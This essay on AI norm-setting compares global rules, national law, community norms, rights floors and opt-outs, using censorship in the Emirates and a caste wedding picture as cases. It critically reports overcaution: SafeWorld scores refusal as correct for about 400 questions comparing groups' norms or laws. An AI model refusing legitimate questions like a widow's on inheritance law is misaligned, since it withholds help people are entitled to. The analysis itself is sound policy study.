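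Developers in the Gulf have less reason to see local law as an outside constraint. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has released its Falcon models under terms that forbid uses that break applicable law. Such terms don't list what the developer removed to comply with the law. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, launched an Arabic chatbot in 2025 and promoted its knowledge of Islamic culture and values. A local developer may represent dialects and customs much better than an American one but have much less freedom to disagree with its government.

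### Whether a notice satisfies principle 23

A notice about a legally required omission is useful because it stops the user from mistaking a censored answer for a complete one and tells them to look elsewhere. It also lets journalists count such omissions. But under principle 23, a company should honour human rights as far as it can, so a notice is only enough if the company has already made the omission as small as possible.

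In Mansoor's case, OpenAI would first need to find out whether Emirati law required it to omit the criticism. A vague complaint from an official is not the same as a court order. If there was an order, the company could challenge it, interpret it narrowly or apply it only in the Emirates. ChatGPT might still be able to give the date of the trial, the charges and the UN experts' call for Mansoor's release. If it refused to discuss him at all and cited the law, its explanation would be accurate about the reason but would hide how much OpenAI had chosen to withhold.

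Under Guiding Principle 21, a company should publish enough information for outsiders to judge how well it has dealt with its effects on human rights, and a notice in one user's chat doesn't do that. For OpenAI, that would mean regularly publishing which laws it had applied, which subjects it had restricted and how many orders it had challenged. The United Nations also says that a company's communications should not endanger the people affected. A notice about banned gay content could endanger a user if a relative or a police officer found it in their chat history. OpenAI could reduce the danger by wording the notice more generally and letting people delete it, although a vaguer notice would be less informative.

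If a separate filter removes a passage, the system can record what it removed and display a notice. But Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets by training an existing model further, which can change the answers the model generates. A model trained to favour a government's view might never produce the missing passage, so a filter would have nothing to flag. OpenAI could look for such gaps by asking the local and global versions the same questions and comparing the answers, but it would have to know which questions to ask.

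### Whether a ban on information is persecution

OpenAI's red line on persecution probably doesn't cover most bans on information. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court defines persecution as severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the group they belong to. A chatbot that won't explain the history of gay rights restricts what its users can learn, but that alone is unlikely to be severe enough. OpenAI also lists persecution alongside torture, genocide and human trafficking, which suggests that it means abuses much worse than withholding information.

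The red line would clearly apply if a government asked the model to search people's messages for signs that they were gay so that police could arrest them. OpenAI's commitment to privacy and its ban on mass surveillance would also rule this out. Principle 23 leads to the same result regardless of local law, because a company should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as it would the risk of committing a crime.

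Some information bans fall between these cases. Suppose a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality asks a model whether the police can search his phone, and the law forbids the model to answer. He is asking for information critical to his safety, which OpenAI says people should be able to get easily. The Oversight Board's reasoning about Nigeria also supports answering him, because the danger created by the law makes the information more important. OpenAI has not said whether a legal ban should override its promise of easy access to such information.

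The red line against "scaled exclusion" may fit broad bans better. If every chatbot in a country refused to mention a minority's rights or an opposition party's programme, the exclusion would be on a large scale. But OpenAI's statement doesn't define exclusion, and a government could argue that a ban on certain content applies to everyone equally. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing examples on either side of the line, as it does for many other rules in the Model Spec.

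### Staying in the market or leaving it

The best argument for staying is that most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, such as studying, writing letters or understanding a medical result, and would lose that help if OpenAI left. They might move to a local chatbot with more restrictions and no notices. Albergotti points out that they could also run open models without restrictions, but that takes some skill and often a better computer. The Guiding Principles support taking this loss seriously, because a company thinking of ending a relationship should consider how doing so would affect human rights.

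Staying can also give a company influence. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and the Emirates wants access to them. OpenAI could use this influence to insist that notices appear in the government version, or that schools get the consumer rules. It should do so before signing a contract, since the United Nations notes that companies can reduce human rights risks while drawing one up.

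The argument for leaving is that the government can also influence the company. MGX, an Emirati investment firm that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a huge new funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors when it signed the November agreements. A company that needs a government's money is less likely to refuse its requests. Other governments will also notice what the Emirates gets and may ask for the same, so a small concession in one country can lead to concessions in many others.

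Google's experience in China supports both sides. In 2006 it launched a censored Chinese search engine that told users when it had removed results, much as OpenAI now promises to do. The notices did not lead to less censorship. In 2010, after hackers targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, Google stopped censoring its results and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. This ended Google's part in the censorship, but China later blocked its services, and most people there kept using censored search engines from other companies.

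It seems better for OpenAI to keep offering consumer ChatGPT in the Emirates than to withdraw it, as long as the omissions are narrow and users can see that something is missing. That would change if the government required OpenAI to identify people who asked forbidden questions, or to tell users things it knew were false. Notices would not protect people from being identified, and attaching one to a deliberate falsehood would be absurd.

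The government version needs a stricter standard because OpenAI would be helping to build the restrictions, not just obeying a law that applies to everyone. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to an abuse should stop contributing and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm. OpenAI can refuse to train a political line into a model for schools and still sell the ministry a tool for checking food permits.

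## The choices open to a model developer

A government that wants a chatbot to follow its political line is asking the developer to adopt a norm, and so is a student who reports a picture of carol singers. Courts, tribal councils, charities and companies have dealt with similar requests. Their cases are easier to compare by asking who stated the norm, whom it burdened, whether that person could leave, and who decided.

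| Case | Who stated the norm | Who bore the cost | Could they leave? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol singers outside a mosque | A student in India | Christians who sing in public, and users who want the picture | A user can switch models | Nobody yet |
| Caste field at the shelter | Charity staff | Clients from lower castes | Only by giving up the shelter | Two software designers |
| *Martinez* | The Pueblo's council | Women who married out, and their children | Yes, by losing their home | The same council, once the federal courts declined |
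| *Lovelace* | Canada's parliament | Indian women who married out | She wanted to return | A UN committee, then parliament |
| *Dickson* | The nation's General Assembly | Members who lived elsewhere | She wanted a fuller part | The Supreme Court of Canada |
| *Bhe* | A 1927 act, textbooks and old judgments | Daughters, sisters and widows | Not once the man had died without a will | South Africa's Constitutional Court |
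| *Shah Bano* | Textbooks and Muslim organisations | Divorced women | Not without the husband's agreement | India's Supreme Court, then parliament |
| *Molla Sali* | Greece's highest civil court | A widow | Her husband had tried to, by making a will | The European Court of Human Rights |
| Video of two beaten men | The attackers, and a law against gay relationships | The two men | No | Meta's moderators, then the Oversight Board |

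The people who stated the norm were rarely at risk of being harmed by it. The Vuntut Gwitchin are the main exception, because anyone in the assembly that chose the residency rule might one day have to move to Whitehorse for a job or hospital care. That is a good reason to trust their rule more than Santa Clara's ordinance, which could never exclude a male councillor's own children.

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can use another one, but the person a model harms is often not its user. The Nigerian video would still have had 3.6 million views if the two men in it had closed any Facebook accounts they had.

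The cases differ most in who decided and whom they heard from beforehand. Julia Martinez lost, but she argued her case before judges who had to give reasons. The shelter's clients never spoke to the designers, the two men never spoke to Meta's moderators, and nobody asked a Christian choir about the picture. A developer usually decides without hearing from the person the decision will harm.

### A wedding picture and a panel of 100

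Suppose a developer shows 100 people in India a generated picture of a wedding between a Dalit man and a woman from a dominant caste. Seventy of them call it harmful, but only one of the ten Dalits on the panel does. Whether the picture is labelled harmful depends on how the developer combines their answers.

| Method | Share calling the picture harmful | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% | Harmful |
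| Dalit members get 16.6% of the weight, the Scheduled Castes' share of the 2011 census | (0.166 × 1/10) + (0.834 × 69/90) = 65.6% | Harmful |
| Dalit members get half the weight, as the affected group | (0.5 × 1/10) + (0.5 × 69/90) = 43.3% | Not harmful |
| Rights floor | Votes cannot settle the question | Not harmful |

A Dalit member's vote has to count more than six times as much as anyone else's to change the result. At exactly six times, the two sides tie at 75 weighted votes each. Matching the panel to the census makes little difference, since a group can be a sixth of the population and lose every vote.

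The arithmetic doesn't determine which weight is right or who the affected group is. The bride's father might insist that the picture affects him most because it insults his family's honour. Couples like the one in the picture have a better claim, because a filter would treat them as something to hide, but the panel may not include any. Ten people is also a small sample, so even if the developer had picked them at random, the true share of Dalits who see no harm could be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly all.

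The group-aware formula from *Collective Constitutional AI* would reject both the label and its opposite. If the software put the Dalit members in one group and everyone else in the other, "this picture is harmful" would score 0.10 × 0.77 = 0.08, and "this picture is harmless" would score 0.90 × 0.23 = 0.21. Both are far below the cut-off of 0.723. Huang and colleagues chose that cut-off to keep 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The formula protects the dissenters but leaves the developer without a rule, so the model keeps doing what it did before.

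Under a rights floor, the developer first asks whether acting on the label would violate a right that no vote can remove. Blocking a picture doesn't stop a wedding, but a filter that blocked this couple's picture and allowed pictures of same-caste couples would discriminate by caste. It would also support a norm that India's Supreme Court, in *Shakti Vahini*, refused to let caste assemblies enforce. The answer would be the same if all 100 members objected.

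The developer should still ask the 70 for their reasons. Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, found that Stable Diffusion's images equated being Indian with being high-caste and showed Dalits with markers of poverty. If the picture showed the groom in rags beside a bride in silk, some panel members may have objected to the stereotype, and the developer should correct the picture.

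### One global rule

The simplest choice is to write one set of principles, train one model on it and give that model to everyone. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and training then favours that answer. A model trained on a principle such as "show adults marrying whom they choose" would draw the wedding for a user in Lucknow or Boston. A model trained on Anthropic's 2023 principle of preferring the answer least likely to offend a non-western audience might refuse both users.

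The main drawback is that a few people at one company write rules for users all over the world. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether the public could help write them. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on the votes of American adults and the other written by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

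The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of the BBQ test. It scored about the same as the other model in general knowledge (72.3 against 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 against 85.2 per cent). These results are good evidence that ordinary people can supply usable rules, but weaker evidence about conflicts between norms, because the participants mostly agreed with one another and the researchers left the model to resolve any clash between principles.

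The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows a particular principle. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reports that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models.

The best reply to the objection about power is that people can read and dispute a single written rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* prefers written constitutions to the opaque choices of crowdworkers for this reason. With a global rule, the model also doesn't have to guess a user's nationality, caste or religion, so the Dalit groom gets the same answer as anyone else.

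### National law by country

A developer can instead detect the user's country and apply that country's law through a filter, hidden instructions or a library of rules that the model consults. Indian law allows the couple to marry and doesn't forbid pictures of their wedding, so the model would draw the wedding whatever the panel thought.

A model that follows local law follows unjust laws as well as good ones. South Africa banned marriages between white people and others until 1985, and a developer following its law could easily have treated a picture of such a wedding as promoting a crime. The best reply is that voters and courts can change a bad law, while a company that overrides the law may answer to nobody. This reply is convincing in a democracy with independent courts, but much less so where the government bans criticism of the law. The company's local staff may also go to prison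 if it disobeys.

Models have also been poor at applying local rules. *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tests them with 2,342 questions covering 50 countries, based on 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 public policies. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, generated the norms and policies. Models then checked them, partly against the web, and crowdworkers did a final check.

The researchers scored each answer on two measures:

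coverage = relevant rules the answer mentions ÷ all relevant rules

faithfulness = relevant rules the answer mentions ÷ all rules it mentions

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.38 for coverage and 0.16 for faithfulness, although it had generated the rules itself. It also had to choose among four kinds of response, such as warning about a particular rule or simply answering. It chose correctly 28.5 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Giving it the relevant rules raised coverage to 0.51, but it still chose the right kind of response only a third of the time.

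Yin and colleagues then trained a small model on 45,746 pairs of better and worse answers. It chose the right kind of response 47 per cent of the time and scored 0.52 for coverage, but only 0.15 for faithfulness. All these models are now far out of date, and current ones would probably do much better.

Mistakes in the rules themselves are harder to fix with a stronger model. For example, India leaves the regulation of cow slaughter to its states, but Yin and colleagues write that national law prohibits it and some states allow it. A developer that wants to follow national law needs lawyers to check its library of rules.

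### Community norms as found

Under this option, the developer accepts a community's answers as given and trains the model or a filter on them, or lets the community write instructions for its own version. If the majority vote decided, the model would refuse to draw the wedding. This harms the minority within the community, in this case the nine Dalit members and any couple like the one in the picture.

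Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the best case for customisation by community. They doubt that people would agree on one ethics even under ideal conditions, and think societies hold together through conventions and institutions for managing disagreement. They argue that a model meant for every setting becomes bland because its developers choose defaults that suit the strictest setting. A mildly offensive joke may suit a comedy writer's assistant but not technical support. They would therefore let communities shape the systems they use "while respecting broader societal constraints".

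The decision about the wedding picture depends on those constraints, which Leibo and colleagues mostly leave open. They mainly aim to keep conflict from getting out of control, and someone could argue that a picture that upsets 70 people in 100 threatens the peace. But they also cite enforced school desegregation in the United States as a case where a society can function under a law many people dislike. They respond to the charge of relativism by saying that researchers can rigorously study how societies manage conflict, even though the norms differ. That is true, but a society can also keep the peace by making its weaker members put up with their losses.

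*SafeWorld* shows what can go wrong when a developer treats all norms as equally beyond question. It counts refusal as the correct response to about 400 questions that either compare two groups' norms or laws or impose one group's rules on another. Refusing the second kind of question protects people from outsiders. But a widow who asks whether civil or Islamic law would leave her better off needs an answer, which requires comparing the two.

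Asking the minority within the community separately would reduce the main drawback of this choice. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop with 16 queer people at an AI conference. They split into four groups, and each group had 30 minutes to analyse one kind of system.

The group that examined therapy chatbots for queer young people worried that the training data might describe queerness as an illness. It also pointed out that a chatbot may be worth using despite the harm where supportive therapists are unavailable or dangerous to see. A general panel might have overlooked this benefit and recommended banning the product.

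The participants had technical backgrounds. Pranav and colleagues also did not compare their findings with an ordinary audit, so they can't show that the workshop found harms an audit would have missed. Separate sessions would also help in the wedding example, since a Dalit member may not want to contradict dominant-caste neighbours in front of them. But the developer still has to decide what to do when the two groups disagree.

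### A rights floor with variation above it

A developer can build a rights floor in two stages, first training the base model on a short list of rights and then letting regional versions differ on everything else. Before adding a community's label, a reviewer checks whether enforcing it would discriminate or fail the limitation test. Leibo and colleagues suggest an architecture that could support this, in which a base model has guardrails and other developers adapt it.

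The model would draw the wedding, and local custom would guide the clothes, food and rituals. A Punjabi bride might wear red, and a bride in Kerala might wear cream and gold. Critics object that the rights are Western and that a company has no authority to impose them.

#### Whether human rights are Western

In the *Philippine Law Journal*, Adelman traces universal rights to a Western political theory that justified the rise of a property-owning class. That theory gave people the freedom to speak and own property, but no right to food or shelter. Even so, Adelman thinks it may be too cynical to deny that the idea of human rights is progressive and liberating.

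The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes rights to food and shelter, but a developer could easily base its model's minimum standards on free speech and privacy alone. That would leave out the rights that matter most to many poor users.

Governments responded to the broader charge in the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), which 171 states adopted by consensus. Paragraph 5 declares all human rights universal and indivisible. It says that national and regional particularities, and historical, cultural and religious backgrounds, "must be borne in mind", but that every state has a duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political, economic or cultural system. A state may therefore consider its culture when deciding how to protect a right, but must still protect it.

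The declaration is strong evidence that governments outside the West accept human rights in principle, but weaker evidence of what their people believe, because many of those governments were unelected.

The Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im accepts more of the criticism. In a chapter of *Human rights in cross-cultural perspectives* (1992), which he edited, he argues that people should first debate a right within their own tradition and then discuss it with people from others. His example is amputation for theft, a punishment found in the Quran. Believers are unlikely to accept an outsider's verdict that it is cruel, but an argument from Islamic sources for restricting its use might persuade them. Mashood Baderin's introduction to An-Na'im's essays, *Abdullahi An-Na'im's Philosophy on Islam and Human Rights* (2010), quotes An-Na'im's view that human rights work only with "sufficient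 cultural and religious legitimacy".

An-Na'im (2010) says in *Transcending Imperialism* that no society can dictate values to others, and that universal values must come from self-determination and dialogue. But he wants human rights and the rule of law to restrain people who dominate others, within nations as well as between them. By that standard, a caste assembly that punishes a couple is as objectionable as a foreign power that imposes its values.

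Reform from within can also endanger the reformers. An-Na'im's teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, taught a liberating version of Islam, and Sudan executed him on political charges in 1985. People like him need the protection that a rights floor is meant to give.

The wedding picture has support within India. B.R. Ambedkar, the Dalit lawyer who led the drafting of its constitution, argued in 1936 that intermarriage was the real remedy for caste. To explain why it drew the picture, a model can cite Ambedkar and the Supreme Court without mentioning a treaty. If a developer finds no such support in a community, it should check whether it has understood the norm and the right correctly. But if people risk violence by criticizing a norm, their silence doesn't show that they agree with it.

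#### Whether a company has the authority

A court gets its authority from a constitution or statute, hears both sides and gives reasons, and the losing side can often appeal. A developer that overrules 70 members of its panel may have no such authority, and may not hear both sides, give reasons or allow an appeal. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) uses the term *procedural standing* for affected people's ability to contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system.

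One of Mushkani's cases shows that a project can consult people widely and still lose some of what they meant. Participants suggested 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced them to six criteria. The researchers then used majority votes to turn 37,710 comparisons into simple preferences and trained an image model on them. People preferred its pictures to the original model's, but many comparisons were neutral. Mushkani warns that a neutral answer can reflect real disagreement, which a forced choice would hide.

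Courts also give rules meaning over time. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) uses the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park, where courts must later decide whether the ban covers bicycles or an ambulance. A developer's rule has no such record of past decisions, so the model interprets it based on its training. The paper suggests asking participants to judge examples along with each principle. A panel that approved "respect local marriage customs" would then have to decide whether this meant refusing to draw the Dalit groom.

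The charge is right about procedure, but it also applies to the other choices, because a company that follows its panel's majority has still made a decision. Refusing to draw the wedding enforces the norm of the 70 against the couple, whereas the 70 can still disapprove if the model draws it. A company needs more authority to enforce a norm than to leave it unenforced. It therefore needs a stronger justification when the floor leads to a refusal, for example if someone asks for a caricature of the groom that his in-laws could use to humiliate him.

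A developer can also adopt some of a court's procedures, such as publishing the labels it rejects, giving reasons, and letting people on either side appeal to a body it doesn't control. Meta's Oversight Board does part of this, but it is too slow to be the only safeguard, since the Nigerian video stayed up for about five months.

#### Rights that people cannot use

A model can respect someone's rights and still give her dangerous advice. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 messages from fictional people in more than 80 regions who could not use rights they held on paper. None of the messages stated the obstacle, so the models had to infer it. People from the regions correctly recognised 189 of the 200 situations they checked.

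The researchers had another model score the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5. All 15 scored lower for giving advice the person could act on than for understanding the person's situation, by 24 per cent on average. GPT-6.1-Sol had the smallest gap, with 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice. But no model averaged more than 3.08 for the safety of its advice, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave much more usable advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but scored slightly lower on safety.

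Many bad answers assumed that the police were trustworthy or that the person was free to negotiate. Models suggested that a woman under pressure to marry her rapist call the police. They told a child in bonded labour in Pakistan to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

The test is in English, and its main results compare models only with one another, so it's hard to know how a human adviser would have scored. Still, the examples are bad enough to worry a developer that relies on a rights floor. The couple in the picture could ask the police for protection under *Shakti Vahini*, but the officer at the nearest station might be the bride's cousin. A model should ask whether they are safe and whom they trust before sending them there. A lawyer or women's organisation in another district may be a better first contact.

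### Individual choice with an opt-out

A developer can let each user choose which norms apply, either through a setting or by having the model learn from the user's ratings. The 70 people who objected could then hide such pictures, and the couple could still make theirs. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that methods tailored to individuals predicted people's harm ratings much better than methods based on consensus. All its raters were in the United States and worked in English, so the result may not hold in India.

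The main drawback of the hidden-picture setting is that it can affect other people. If a wedding photographer uses it to create a website, Dalit customers may find no couples like themselves there. The best reply is that people already choose what to look at, and nobody has a right to make a stranger look at their wedding picture. This argument works if the setting controls only what the user sees. The setting shouldn't change what a business shows its customers or how a model ranks them.

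The developer also has to choose a default. If the model draws the picture unless the user objects, the 70 have to make a small effort to opt out, whereas the opposite default makes the couple ask for permission. Because relatives may control the setting, people should be able to override it for a single request. As *Molla Sali* suggests, the model shouldn't guess the setting from a user's caste or religion.

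### Describing the norm without enforcing it

The developer can also train the model to explain a community's norm and let the user decide. The model would consult a dated record of norms, including who disagreed with them. If an inter-caste couple asked for a picture of their wedding for the invitation, the model would draw it without comment, because a warning about caste would be insulting. If they asked how their relatives might react, the model should tell them.

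If the model said "Indians consider this marriage harmful", it would turn the panel's vote into a false statement about a country. It would be more accurate to say that 70 of 100 panel members objected to a picture of such a marriage, but nine of the ten Dalit members did not. This wording shows the disagreement that a single label would hide.

The main drawback of only describing a community's norms is that it doesn't settle what the model should do when it has to act. An image generator must either draw the picture or not, and a model that ranks applicants for a flat can't avoid the issue by explaining that some landlords prefer tenants of their own caste. Repeating a norm may also make it seem more common than it is and encourage people to follow it.

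People who want to break a norm often need to know about it more than those who follow it. Before a couple who plan to marry across caste announce their engagement, they need to know whether an assembly in the bride's village has punished others for doing so. If the model avoided the subject to keep from spreading prejudice, they might not find out until her relatives arrived.
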